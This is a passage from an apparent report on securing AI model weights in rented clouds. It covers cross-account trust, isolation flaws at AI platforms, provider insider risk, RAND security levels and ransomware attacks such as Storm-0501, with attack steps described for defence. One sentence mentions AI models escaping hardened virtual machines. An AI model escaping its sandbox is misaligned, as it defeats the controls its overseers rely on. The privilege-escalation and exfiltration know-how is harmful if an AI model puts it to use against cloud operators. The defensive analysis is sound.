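AWS's answer is an external ID. The monitoring company assigns each customer a unique value and includes it whenever it takes on a role for that customer. The developer adds its own value to the trust policy:

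```
"Condition": {"StringEquals": {"sts:ExternalId": "12345"}}
```

If the other customer enters the developer's role, the monitoring company sends that customer's value, perhaps 67890, and AWS refuses the request. The company has to choose the values itself, because a customer who could choose one could enter another customer's value.

Many customers would probably omit the condition if everything worked without it. AWS therefore tells service companies to try each new role without the correct ID, and to store the role's identifier only once that attempt fails.

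An external ID does not protect against an intruder who controls the monitoring company, because that intruder can send any customer's ID. Only the role's permissions then limit what the intruder can do, so a company that tracks costs should not have permission to read storage.

AWS's own services can be confused deputies too. For example, an outsider can use CloudTrail to send logs to someone else's bucket if the bucket's policy lets CloudTrail write to it without conditions. AWS's sample resource control policy (RCP) against this applies whenever a request identifies a source account, so outsiders whose accounts belong to no organization can't avoid the check.

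### From GitHub to AWS administrator in 72 hours

Software companies often use GitHub to install new versions of their programs in the cloud. They used to store an AWS key in GitHub to allow this. With a newer method, OpenID Connect, GitHub signs a short statement that identifies the repository and the job. If the statement has GitHub's signature and meets the conditions in an AWS role's trust policy, AWS issues temporary credentials, so there is no permanent key to steal.

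Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes a company that lost control of its AWS environment through such a link in 2025. An employee's code editor installed an update containing malicious code that stole the employee's GitHub token. Two days later, intruders explored the company's GitHub environment and obtained the credentials of a service account, a login for programs. On the third day, they used that account to obtain temporary credentials for the role that installed software in production.

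That role had permission to create other roles, and the intruders created one with full administrator rights. They went from a stolen token to control of the AWS environment in less than 72 hours. They then read files in S3 buckets, shut down production machines and databases, and made the company's internal code repositories public. The company noticed three days after the first compromise and quickly removed their access.

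The link worked as the company had configured it. Temporary credentials protect against someone finding an old key years later, but these intruders could request new credentials.

Google Cloud blames the installation role's excessive permissions and recommends several changes:

- Remove its standing permission to create roles or attach permissions to them, and require a second person's approval or a time limit when an installation needs either.
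- If the role only has to update existing infrastructure, don't let it create new sets of resources.
- Replace long-lived GitHub tokens with ones that expire soon and cover specific repositories.
- Raise an immediate alert when an installation role creates an administrator.

The first change matters more than the second because an update on AWS can also add resources, including roles. A developer whose installations regularly need new roles can require a permissions boundary on each role.

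Google Cloud also argues that a perimeter around the data would have stopped the intruders from copying it, even with stolen credentials. That is probably right for the administrator role they created. The installation role is harder to confine because GitHub normally runs the jobs that use it on machines outside the customer's network. The perimeter therefore needs an exception for those machines, which a developer can avoid by running the jobs on its own machines inside the network.

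The trust policy can also limit access to jobs that come from one repository and run in a GitHub environment where a second person must approve them. If it accepts any repository in the company, an intruder can choose the least protected one. GitHub now has a format that identifies a repository permanently, because someone who takes over an abandoned name might otherwise inherit the access granted to it.

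Attackers often enter cloud environments through third parties that the victim trusts. Google Cloud's incident responders found that 21 percent of the cloud intrusions they handled in the second half of 2025 began with a compromised third party. In one campaign, intruders stole the access tokens of Salesloft Drift, a sales application, and used them to export data from the Salesforce tenants of companies that had connected the application.

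### Why these links go unnoticed

A network diagram doesn't show a trust policy or an application's permissions, because neither adds a route or a firewall rule. They also produce no traffic until someone uses them. When a project ends, its engineers may delete the machines to stop the hourly charges but leave the role, which costs nothing. Anyone who finds the role years later can't easily tell whether removing it would break something.

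The trust is also recorded away from the people who most need to know about it. On AWS, the trust policy belongs to the account that grants the trust, and administrators of the trusted account can't list all the roles in other accounts that trust their principals. Microsoft's test tenant could look unimportant to anyone who judged it by its contents, because the permissions that made it valuable were in the corporate tenant.

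A developer should therefore protect each environment as carefully as the most sensitive environment that trusts it. In the chain from A to C, the developer should either protect a researcher's notebook role as if it could read weights or remove the link.

### Taking an inventory

According to Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative tenant overview*, securing tenants, applications and their identities requires a complete inventory of them. On AWS, IAM Access Analyzer reads the policies on roles, buckets and keys and lists those that grant access to outsiders. The customer chooses whether "outsider" means anyone outside the account or anyone outside the organization.

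Scanners can also catch a risky link before anyone creates it. Datadog's *Cross-account IAM assume role policy without external ID or MFA* describes a rule that checks the templates companies use to create AWS roles. The rule assigns high severity to a role that trusts an outside account without requiring an external ID or a second factor.

| Inventory | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
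| Access Analyzer, outsiders to the organization | Roles open to other companies | Links between research and weights accounts |
| Access Analyzer, outsiders to one account | Those links too | The earlier steps in a chain |
| Datadog's template rule | Outside trust without either safeguard | Roles that someone created by hand |
| Entra's list of applications in a tenant | Applications and their permissions there | How well the home tenant protects them |

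All of these read the policies of environments the company already knows about, so they will miss a tenant that an employee created and forgot. An application registered in that tenant will still appear in any tenant that accepted it, so it is better to start with the outside applications that known tenants have accepted.

Inventories of trust relationships also miss copied credentials. If an engineer pastes a weights-account key into a research program, AWS treats the program as a principal of the weights account, even though no policy mentions the research environment. The secrets in Microsoft's stolen email created similar links. Finding such links requires searching code, messages and files for keys.

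Someone then has to decide which links to remove. Microsoft advises customers to look most closely at privileges held by identities that are unknown or no longer in use, and at applications that act without a signed-in user. The date a link was last used helps, but an intruder's activity also makes an old link look current. Requiring a named owner to renew each link is more reliable, because a link that nobody can explain then expires.

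*Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a tracker of Microsoft's documentation, records a new feature that lets administrators in one tenant manage others. The two tenants must first set up an explicit relationship that limits the available roles, and the managed tenant can see what the outside administrators do. The feature covers people who administer tenants, so a company would still have to review applications like the one in the test tenant separately.

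## Failures of isolation between customers of AI platforms and clouds

A developer can find and remove trust links it created, but it can't inspect the isolation between itself and a provider's other customers. It usually learns of a weakness there only when someone reports one. In 2024 Wiz published three such reports about AI platforms, companies that run AI models for their customers. These platforms rent machines from the large clouds, so their customers depend on the platform's isolation as well as the cloud's. In all three cases Wiz got past the platform's isolation, but the cloud's held.

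Each time, Wiz started as an ordinary customer. It could run its own code without breaking in, because models and training jobs can contain code and these platforms sell the service of running it. Wiz's *SAPwned* argues that this makes AI services more prone to isolation flaws. Wiz sells cloud security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the three companies accepted the findings and fixed the flaws.

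### Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core

Hugging Face let anyone upload a model and try it through a shared service called Inference API, which ran the models in containers in one Kubernetes cluster on Amazon's cloud. Many models were pickle files, which can hide code. Hugging Face scanned these files and marked the dangerous ones, but still ran them.

Nothing stopped a customer's container from obtaining the cloud identity of the machine it ran on. The cluster accepted that identity, and Wiz used it to read secrets in the cluster. A malicious customer could have gone on to access other customers' private models. Wiz recommended an AWS setting that prevents containers from obtaining the machine's identity, and described leaving it off as a fairly common mistake.

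A second Hugging Face service, Spaces, hosts customers' applications. Wiz found that the running applications were well isolated, but the stage that builds them was not. Each build stored its result in an internal registry shared by many customers, and any build could overwrite what the others had stored. An intruder could therefore have replaced another customer's application. Wiz advised requiring a login even for internal registries.

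Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues and further segmented the areas where models run. It considered banning pickle files but kept them, with scans and warnings, because many people in the field still use them. According to TechTarget, Hugging Face detected suspicious activity in Spaces that June and had to reset keys and tokens.

Replicate, which also runs models that customers upload, had restricted its containers more carefully. A customer's container had no special rights on the machine and no login to the cluster. But it shared a network connection with one of Replicate's own containers, which was logged in to a central queue over an unencrypted link. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* explains that this queue held the requests and results of many customers. The queue required a password, but Wiz could use the session that was already open. It tested this on a second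 account of its own, where it read a request and changed the answer. Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024, and Replicate promptly added protections, which Wiz doesn't describe.

The business software company SAP put a network filter around each customer's container in SAP AI Core, its service for training and running models, but a container could use an exemption to bypass the filter. Several internal services past the filter required no login because SAP treated its internal network as trusted. The security company Wiz found six shared file systems with code and training data in folders labelled by customer. Wiz also gained administrator access to the whole cluster.

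| Platform | What customers shared | Missing boundary | What an intruder could have reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, Inference API | A Kubernetes cluster | Between a container and its machine's identity | Other customers' private models |
| Hugging Face, Spaces | A registry of application images | Between one customer's images and another's | Other customers' applications |
| Replicate | A queue of requests | Between a customer's container and the platform's | Prompts and results, including the power to change them |
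| SAP AI Core | A cluster, file systems and internal services | Logins inside the internal network | Training data, models and customers' cloud credentials |

SAP's repair took the longest. Wiz reported the flaws on January 25, 2024, and SAP fixed the first on February 16 and replaced the exposed secrets. Twelve days later, Wiz bypassed the repair using two new flaws. SAP had fixed everything by May 15. Wiz reports that none of its work compromised customer data at SAP or Replicate.

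Customers had given credentials for their own AWS and Azure accounts to SAP AI Core so that training jobs could fetch data. As cluster administrator, Wiz could read these credentials in plain text. Each customer risked whatever its key could access, which could be a single bucket or, with an administrator's key, everything in the account. So a customer's own account structure can't prevent a platform's failure, but it can limit the damage.

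The same weaknesses can appear inside one company. A developer that runs the jobs of many research teams in a single Kubernetes cluster has to separate those teams as SAP has to separate its customers. Wiz attributes part of the problem to Kubernetes, where the software that manages the cluster shares machines, identities and networks with the jobs running in it.

### Why a container is a weaker boundary than a virtual machine

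The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs on almost every rented accelerator, has also had isolation flaws. It gives containers access to a machine's graphics processors (GPUs), the usual accelerators for AI. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) lists the toolkit and the three platforms among the AI infrastructure that Wiz has investigated.

In September 2024 NVIDIA fixed a flaw in its Container Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, that could let a malicious container reach the files of the machine it ran on. The fix was incomplete, so NVIDIA issued another in February 2025 under CVE-2025-23359. In July 2025 it fixed a separate flaw with a similar effect, CVE-2025-23266. On a machine shared by several customers, any of the three could have exposed one customer's model to another.

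The toolkit has to run with full rights on the machine because it connects each new container to the GPU's driver and files. A flaw in it therefore gives an attacker much more access than a flaw in an ordinary program. The kernel that containers share is another weak point, because it accepts hundreds of different system calls, and a flaw in how it handles any of them may let a program escape its container.

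An intruder who takes over a virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, which offers far fewer ways in. The hypervisor is the software that divides the physical machine. If each customer has a separate virtual machine with its own GPUs, someone who escapes from a container finds only that customer's files. The large clouds rent out machines this way, which is one reason their isolation survived the failures at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP.

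Platforms still use containers because they start in seconds and let many small jobs share expensive GPUs. Keeping a virtual machine ready for every customer who wants to try a model once would leave much of the hardware idle. A reasonable compromise is to put each customer's containers in a virtual machine that no other customer uses. Virtual machines can also fail, and OpenAI's own models have found ways out of hardened ones.

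### An outsider as administrator of another tenant

In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Microsoft's services used internal tokens to act for users when communicating with one another. An old interface to the directory, Azure AD Graph, accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. Someone with their own tenant could therefore have acted as any user, including a Global Administrator, in almost any other customer's tenant.

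Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, and Microsoft fixed it within days. In August Microsoft also stopped applications from requesting such tokens for the old interface. It registered the flaw as CVE-2025-55241 in early September, and Mollema published his account later that month. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw.

No arrangement of subscriptions, networks or permissions would have stopped an intruder, because the flaw was in the service that controls who is an administrator. Rules requiring a second factor or an approved device didn't apply to these tokens. A Global Administrator can also take control of every Azure subscription in the tenant, so an intruder with that role could have taken over both research and weights even if they were in separate subscriptions. A second tenant wouldn't have helped much, since the same flaw affected both tenants.

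Detection would also have been difficult. Requesting the tokens and reading the directory through the old interface left no entries in the victim's logs. Changes to the directory left a record, but under the name of the administrator the intruder was impersonating.

An archive at another cloud provider would have survived only if its administrators didn't sign in through Entra. Many companies also use Entra as the login for AWS and Google Cloud, so an intruder who controlled the directory could have reached those clouds too. The theft of a Microsoft signing key in 2023 was a similar failure, and customers' own settings offered little protection against it.

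### Twelve platforms in October 2026

In October 2026 attackers reached a whole series of companies that host AI models or developers' programs. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, counted nine that had disclosed incidents by October 30. They collected the causes that the companies had given so far:

| Platform | Date | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | October 6 | Stolen credentials |
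| Andromeda | October 9 | Part of an "industry-wide attack" |
| Zeabur | October 14 | Stolen credentials |
| Lightning AI | October 15 | Stolen credentials |
| OpenCode | October 16–17 | An old system |
| Railway | October 20 | Intruders gained higher rights in its build system |
| Warp | October 23 | An outside supplier |
| CommandCode | October 28 | None |
| Northflank | October 30 | None |

In early November they added Brev, which belongs to NVIDIA, as well as Trigger.dev and Chainstack. Zeabur is shutting down because of its incident.

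Most of these cases differ from the isolation flaws Wiz found in 2024. An isolation flaw lets a customer reach another customer's data without any credential for it. An intruder with stolen credentials gets the access their owner had, even when the platform's isolation works as designed. Better virtual machines don't prevent this, so the platform has to give each login less access, make it expire sooner and restrict where it works from. The incident Railway described is the closest to an isolation flaw, because customers' code runs in build systems, but Railway's report was preliminary.

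The attackers were mostly looking for stored keys that give access to AI models. Criminals can resell that access while the key's owner pays the bill, a practice known as LLMjacking. OpenCode and CommandCode instead blamed attempted distillation, in which someone uses a stronger model's answers to train another model. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp reported signs that the attackers had used a swarm of AI agents.

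Fireworks, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, had two security incidents. On October 6, intruders used its internal credentials to take account information and customers' stored secrets. The second incident began on October 23 at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. According to the company's updated notice, quoted by Greig in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026), the intruders used that provider the next day "to reach Fireworks development machines" and ran their own program there. They obtained billing records and customers' datasets.

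The intruders also reached a few customers' unfinished model weights, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, likewise lists model weights among the affected data. The intruders got to these weights through a supplier's supplier, which the customers had probably never assessed. Fireworks hasn't explained how the intruders got from the provider to its machines, so it isn't clear whether they used an administrator's stolen login or a flaw in the isolation.

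Fireworks replaced credentials, removed excess permissions and narrowed the network paths between its systems. 杨 adds that Fireworks moved training jobs to an environment with extra network and storage protection. Fireworks also switched off self-service dataset uploads and downloads for some services, which made them less convenient for customers.

Three large customers traced incidents of their own to Fireworks, as David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, recounts:

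- Uber had built a separate cloud environment for Fireworks. An intruder used the supplier's valid credentials to read driver's licence data there, and Uber's alerts didn't go off.
- Cursor, which makes a code editor, had given Fireworks a key to a bucket of records from its coding agents. Some of those records contained other credentials, which led to a tampered extension in Cursor's copy of an extension marketplace.
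- Notion found chat transcripts among the exposed data. They came from fewer than 1 percent of its workspaces, and most couldn't be linked to a particular one, according to Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*.

Uber's separate environment may well have kept the intruder out of Uber's other systems, but it couldn't protect the data that Uber had put in that environment for Fireworks to use. Cursor's case shows that a key with limited permissions can lead to wider access, because the bucket contained secrets that nobody had meant to share.

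Read and McCarthy tracked two keys that companies had given to one of the breached platforms. Someone tested both within 30 minutes of the theft, then checked them every day with a few requests. After four days, one key was used to send about 800,000 requests in thirty hours, and about 90 percent succeeded. The key's policy allowed requests to any region, which spread the load and kept most of it under Amazon's limits.

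Until then, the platform's own machines had been the main users of both keys, while the thieves worked from home internet connections and a rented server. Restricting each key to the platform's IP addresses would probably have blocked the thieves' requests, unless they had sent them through the platform. A spending alert would also have helped, but only after the heavy use had begun.

### RAND's five security levels

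The incidents at AI platforms do not show whether Amazon, Google or Microsoft can protect a frontier model. That depends on which attackers the developer wants to defend against. RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each of its classes of attacker, and listed the minimum measures it considered necessary for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main consequences for a rented cloud |
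|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An ordinary cloud account is enough |
| SL2 | Professional criminals who look for easy targets | Weights stay on servers, encrypted, with logged access |
| SL3 | Organized crime groups and the developer's own insiders | A cloud network reserved for sensitive data, and no machines shared with other customers |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Weights behind hardware limits on output, at least in a room of their own |
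| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network |

RAND cited AWS GovCloud, a separate set of regions for sensitive government work, as an example of the network that SL3 needs, and ruled out standard AWS. It suspected that no cloud's standard service could meet SL4, though a specially built one might. In 2024, it considered SL5 impossible for anyone to meet. These are expert estimates, and the experts agreed much less about the upper levels than the lower ones. Some thought SL3 would already stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest attackers.

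The output limit at SL4 shows why a commercial service finds that level hard. RAND suggested that no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights should leave the protected area in a year. For a 2-terabyte model, that gives:

0.05 × 2,000 gigabytes = 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second

At four bytes per token, the protected area could then produce about 800 tokens per second across all its users. A popular chatbot needs many times that. RAND said the right threshold needs more research, and its experts argued heatedly over whether such limits are worth having.

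Even the looser limits at SL3 need care, because an attacker could control many accounts. RAND proposed letting researchers who run their own code on the weights each take out 1 gigabyte a month, with at most 50 such accounts. One account could then remove 12 gigabytes in a year, which is of little use to a thief, but all 50 together could remove 600 gigabytes, more than a 2-terabyte model compressed to a quarter of its size. RAND also mentioned a total limit of 1 percent of the weights per year, which is the only limit that would stop such an attacker.

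RAND also asked for several independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each should hold even if all the others have failed. Suppose an attacker has a chance p of getting through any one layer. The chance of getting through n independent layers is pⁿ, so with p at 10 percent, four layers reduce it to 0.01 percent. But a single failure at the provider, like the Entra flaw, may defeat every layer that the customer built there. If the chance of such a failure is c, then:

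chance that all layers fail = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

With c at 1 percent, two layers give 1.99 percent, four give 1.01 percent and eight give almost 1 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a customer soon gains little by adding layers inside one cloud. Protections that don't depend on the provider would help more.

### Whether provider staff could reach Anthropic's weights

The most detailed public argument about trusting a provider concerns Anthropic. It took place in November 2025 beneath the forum post on Anthropic's security commitments. The post's author reasoned as follows:

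1. Anthropic's policy at the time promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Claude, apparently from ordinary data centres in many regions, so copies of the weights were on machines there.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could order a team to take the weights and give it almost unlimited physical access.
4. A competent team with such access could extract the weights from a running machine.
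5. Anthropic was therefore probably not keeping its promise.

The author estimated about a 6 percent chance that, within a year, any of the three companies would consider a theft worth attempting. He didn't think Anthropic's use of these providers was especially reckless, but he objected that the policy promised more than Anthropic could deliver.

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for its partners, but said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Another Anthropic employee argued that the policy didn't cover the scenario, because a May 2025 update had excluded insiders with access to the systems that process weights. He counted people at a partner company with such access as insiders too, and doubted that executives would approve a theft.

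The author objected that nearly everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the wider reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. The employee then explained that he had meant people authorized to use the weights, and doubted that thousands of people at the partners were. That narrowed the exclusion but weakened the reply, because the exclusion would no longer cover a technician who can open a server but isn't authorized to use the weights. The employee guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to copy the weights out, but said he wasn't personally confident of this and would press for clearer wording.

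The argument over wording matters less under Anthropic's current, less specific policy, but the technical question in the third and fourth steps remains.

Another participant defended the providers by citing AWS's Nitro System, the hardware and software on which Amazon runs customers' virtual machines. Amazon designed it so that its own staff cannot log in to a customer's machine or read its memory, even for maintenance. NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gap that would undermine those claims. The post's author answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking it.

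The two were partly discussing different attackers. Nitro is good evidence that customers are safe from a lone technician or a thief with one employee's login, which is the more likely threat. It is weaker evidence that they are safe from Amazon acting as a whole, because Amazon writes and signs the software the protection depends on. An executive could in principle order a changed version, but several engineers would have to cooperate and keep quiet, and Amazon's business would suffer enormous damage if anyone found out.

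### Dedicated hardware and confidential computing

Renting whole machines meets one of RAND's requirements for SL3. Putting them in a separate room, as in SL4, limits who can approach them. Neither measure protects the weights from the provider, which still controls the building, the network and the software that the customer's software runs on.

Confidential computing aims at that problem. The processor keeps a protected area of memory that the rest of the machine, including the provider's software, can't read. In a common arrangement, it works like this:

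1. The developer encrypts the weights before uploading them and keeps the key outside the provider's systems.
2. When a machine starts, its processor calculates a hash of the software in the protected area and signs it with a secret that the chip's maker built in.
3. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program the developer has approved.
4. If they match, the server sends the key in a form that only the protected area can decrypt.
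5. The program decrypts the weights there and returns only the model's answers.

If a provider changed the software, the hash would change and the key server would not release the key. The developer then has to trust the chip's maker instead of the company that runs the data centre. This protects the developer less when one company does both. Google and Amazon both design their own AI chips, and Anthropic uses chips from each.

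RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, but in mid-2024 they didn't consider it ready for production. RAND required the protected area to generate the key for the weights itself and never release it, to run only audited and signed code, and to resist physical attack. GPUs at the time didn't meet the last requirement.

Physical attacks remain the weak point. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on servers with Intel and AMD processors. It requires physical access to the server's memory modules and uses equipment that costs less than $1,000. The researchers extracted the secrets used to sign the hashes, which could make a machine falsely appear to be running approved software. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against attackers with this kind of access, but a provider's own team would have it.

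The approach also suits a finished product better than research. The program that serves a model changes rarely enough that someone can audit each version. Researchers change their training code many times a day, and a key server that had to approve each change would either slow them down badly or approve almost everything.

### Work on SL5, and the evidence still missing

In *Security*, a May 2025 conference talk, Thiergart described the SL5 Task Force, a group of around 40 people from across the industry that she leads with Phil Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology. The task force aims to give American AI developers the option of deploying SL5 within three years. She estimated that most frontier developers were then finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps working on parts of SL4. That was her personal impression, since the companies don't publish their levels.

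The group's main principle is to radically simplify systems, because every extra component can be attacked. Thiergart didn't think the industry could simply copy government practice, because security clearances take too long, many leading researchers aren't American citizens, and strict limits on who may know what would slow the research too much. She also left open whether a model at SL5 could serve customers at all. RAND had run into the same problem and suggested developing sealed devices that hold the weights and only run the model.

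The offline and isolated environments that OpenAI and Anthropic worked on in 2026 close routes to the internet, but they don't remove the provider's own access to rented machines. They therefore don't affect the argument about executives and technicians.

A provider could test the forum argument directly by loading worthless weights onto a standard rack, running them as it runs a real model, and giving an independent team the physical access and staff logins that its own employees have. The team would then try to copy the weights out within a fixed time. RAND's SL4 already calls for regular attempts to steal the weights, though not specifically from the provider's side. If the team succeeded, the test would confirm the argument's fourth step. A failed attempt would count for less, because a better team might still succeed, but it would be far stronger evidence than a design review.

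Developers could also publish facts that don't help a thief, such as how many people at each provider can physically reach machines that hold weights, and whether those machines receive the key only after a check of their software. They could name the maker of the chips that perform the check and say whether the provider could alter the record of who entered the room. Anthropic provided none of this information in its replies on the forum.

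The absence of any known theft by a large provider is weak evidence that none has happened. A copy made from inside a data centre might leave no trace that the developer can see, and national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. The second Fireworks incident shows that intruders can reach unfinished weights through a company that only rents out the machines. That provider's defences may have been much weaker than Amazon's, so the incident is little guide to how well the largest clouds would resist a similar attack.

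## The Storm-0501 attack of 2025 and top-level administrator accounts

A developer's top-level administrators have nearly as much power over its cloud environment as the provider does. Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes how a criminal group, Storm-0501, used such an administrator's login at a large, unnamed company to make itself owner of the company's Azure subscriptions. The group then copied data out, deleted originals and backups, and demanded a ransom.

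### Separate tenants, connected directories

The company had several subsidiaries. Each ran its own Active Directory domain, which manages the logins and computers on an office network, and different subsidiaries had separate Azure tenants. But the domains accepted one another's logins, and servers copied identities from the domains into the tenants' Entra directories, in some cases from one domain into more than one tenant.

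Microsoft's description of the attack begins with the intruders already in control of one domain. They tried to sign in to its tenant as several privileged users but failed, because the company required a second factor and restricted sign-ins. They then moved through the linked domains to a server that copied identities into another tenant. There they found a Global Administrator identity that belonged to no person and had no second factor registered. Its password came from the office directory, so the intruders changed it there and the server copied the new password to the cloud. When Entra prompted them to set up a second factor, they registered their own.

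Another rule required the sign-in to come from a device registered in both the office directory and Entra. It delayed the intruders until they found a server that qualified.

No boundary separated the office network from the most powerful account in the cloud. Microsoft recommends that Global Administrator accounts exist only in the cloud and register a second factor in advance. It has also restricted the permissions of the accounts that copy identities from the office network to the cloud. Google Cloud gives its own customers a stricter rule that would have applied here: only people the company would trust with the top cloud role should administer its sign-in system or anything that system depends on.

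### How a directory role became ownership of every subscription

Entra and Azure have separate permission systems, so a Global Administrator doesn't automatically have access to a storage account. However, Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups* describes a switch that only a Global Administrator can turn on. The switch makes that person User Access Administrator for every subscription in the tenant, who can assign any role to anyone. The intruders used it to make themselves owners of all the subscriptions, so dividing the company's data among subscriptions did not protect it.

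The company had closed some of its storage accounts to the internet. An owner can change that setting, and the intruders reopened the accounts before copying the data.

Microsoft provides the switch so that a customer can regain control of a subscription after its last administrator leaves. According to ADSecurity's *Entra & Azure Elevated Access Revisited*, someone who loses the Global Administrator role keeps the elevated access until an administrator removes it separately. Removing only the intruders' Global Administrator role would therefore have left them in control of the subscriptions. Entra now lists the users who have elevated access and logs each change, which makes leftover access easier to find.

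ADSecurity advises customers to put their most sensitive systems in another tenant, where the switch would not affect them. But Storm-0501 moved from one tenant to another through the office network, so a second tenant for weights has to be as separate as the second organization in the worked design.

### What withstood deletion

After copying the data, the intruders deleted storage accounts, disk snapshots and backups. Several protections got in their way:

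| Protection | What happened |
|---|---|
| Resource locks, which block deletion until someone removes the lock | The intruders removed several |
| Immutability policies, which prevent anyone from changing or deleting stored files | The intruders removed several, but others held |
| Recovery period for deleted encryption keys | Allows the customer to recover a key for 90 days by default |

Resource locks mainly prevent accidents, because an owner can remove them. An immutability policy is stronger once the customer has locked it, because even an owner can't then delete it or shorten its term. Microsoft doesn't report which policies the company had locked, but locking is the most likely reason some survived.

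The intruders encrypted the remaining files with a new key and then deleted the key. Azure keeps deleted keys for a recovery period, so the company could get this one back. Microsoft advises customers to turn on purge protection, which stops anyone from permanently deleting a key before that period ends.

A developer could use a locked policy for its checkpoints at modest cost. Keeping each daily copy of a 2-terabyte model for 30 days takes up 60 terabytes. The policy would prevent deletion but not theft, because an owner could still read the files.

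### Code Spaces, 2014

Code Spaces, a company that stored source code for software developers, had no such protection for its backups. According to its notice to customers, reproduced in *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014), someone flooded its servers with traffic on June 17, 2014. The company then found messages in its AWS control panel from an intruder who demanded a large fee.

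Staff changed the passwords, but the intruder had already created spare logins. The intruder saw the attempt to lock them out and began deleting data, according to Softpedia's *Amazon EC2 Console Breach Shuts Down Code Hosting Service*. By the time Code Spaces regained the panel, it had lost all its disk snapshots, S3 buckets and machine images, and some of its machines. It believed that the intruder had never logged in to the machines, which required private keys, but an intruder can delete a machine through the control plane without logging in to it.

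Infosecurity Magazine's *Code Spaces Demise Exposes Cloud Security Failings* reports that Code Spaces had to close. Talbot (2014) points out in *Code Spaces Falls After Unauthorized AWS Access* that the company had promised customers a full recovery plan. Its "offsite" backups were also lost, so at least some of them must have been reachable from the same control panel. A backup under a different top-level administrator would have given the company something to restart from.

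Changing the passwords first also did Code Spaces serious harm. Storm-0501 had prepared for the same response by making the tenant trust an outside sign-in system that let it sign in as almost any user. A company that discovers such an intruder should find all the extra logins, keys and trusted sign-in systems before it removes any, and then remove them together. Waiting is also risky, since the intruder may be copying data in the meantime.

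### Who is at the top of each cloud

On AWS, the most powerful identities are the management account's administrators and root user. AWS adds an administrator role, named `OrganizationAccountAccessRole` by default, to each new member account, and this role trusts the whole management account. An existing account that joins by invitation doesn't get the role automatically, as AWS notes.

A developer can delete this role from the accounts that hold its weights and keys, but the management account can still regain access. With central root access turned on, the management account can restore a member account's root login, change the email address that login depends on, and remove a bucket policy that denies access to everyone.

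AWS reserves a few tasks for an account's root user, such as restoring permissions after the only administrator has accidentally removed their own. In the worked design's key account, if a mistake in a key's policy locks everyone out, AWS Support can help, but it confirms the request through the root user's registered phone number. If that number belongs to a former employee, the whole archive could remain unreadable.

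Google Cloud has two top roles. An Organization Administrator can take control of any resource in one organization. A super administrator manages the user directory that the organization belongs to, and can take any role in the organization or delete it and everything in it. Super administrators are often the office staff who manage email in Google Workspace.

The developer could create a separate directory for Google Cloud, but if the cloud organization still admits users from the Workspace directory, Workspace super administrators can get in by impersonating them. Google Cloud prefers that companies have fewer super administrators and give email staff less privileged roles. It also warns that someone who can edit the company's domain name records may be able to reset a super administrator's password.

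| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top identity | Management account's root user and administrators | Super administrator | Global Administrator |
| Route to the data | Administrator role in member accounts, or central root access | Gives itself any role in the organization | Turns on access to every subscription |
| Where its power ends | The organization | The directory and its organization | The tenant |

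### Fewer people at the top

AWS's *Best practices for the management account* tells customers to run nothing in the management account that could run elsewhere. SCPs don't restrict that account, and a flaw in a program running there, even a billing script, could give an intruder control of a principal that the member accounts trust.

Many central services let a customer appoint a member account as delegated administrator, so that the people who manage the service don't need to enter the management account. Some of these accounts are nearly as powerful as the management account. The delegated administrator for identity, for example, can restore root logins in other member accounts, so the developer should protect it as carefully as the management account.

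Since November 2024, customers have also been able to delete the root credentials of member accounts centrally (AWS, 2024). Older accounts keep these credentials until someone deletes them. An administrator can still do a few root tasks by opening a root session in the member account, which AWS limits to one task and 15 minutes. For other root tasks, the administrator has to restore the root login, and AWS's *Centralize root access for member accounts* recommends deleting it again afterwards.

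The management account keeps its root user, which needs the strongest login the developer can give it. AWS now requires a second factor for every account's root user within 35 days of the first attempt to sign in to the console. A phone app meets this requirement, but a hardware key is safer because it won't work on a fake login page. AWS allows up to eight devices for each root user, so the developer can keep spares. Google Cloud's *Super administrator account best practices* recommends physical keys for super administrators too.

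Microsoft has required a second factor for signing in to the Azure portal in every tenant since March 2025, according to its *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication*. In October 2025 it began extending the rule to people who change resources through command-line tools and programming interfaces, though customers could postpone that phase to as late as July 1, 2026. The rule doesn't apply to programs that have their own identities. It also wouldn't have stopped Storm-0501, which met the requirement with a device of its own.

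### Rights that expire

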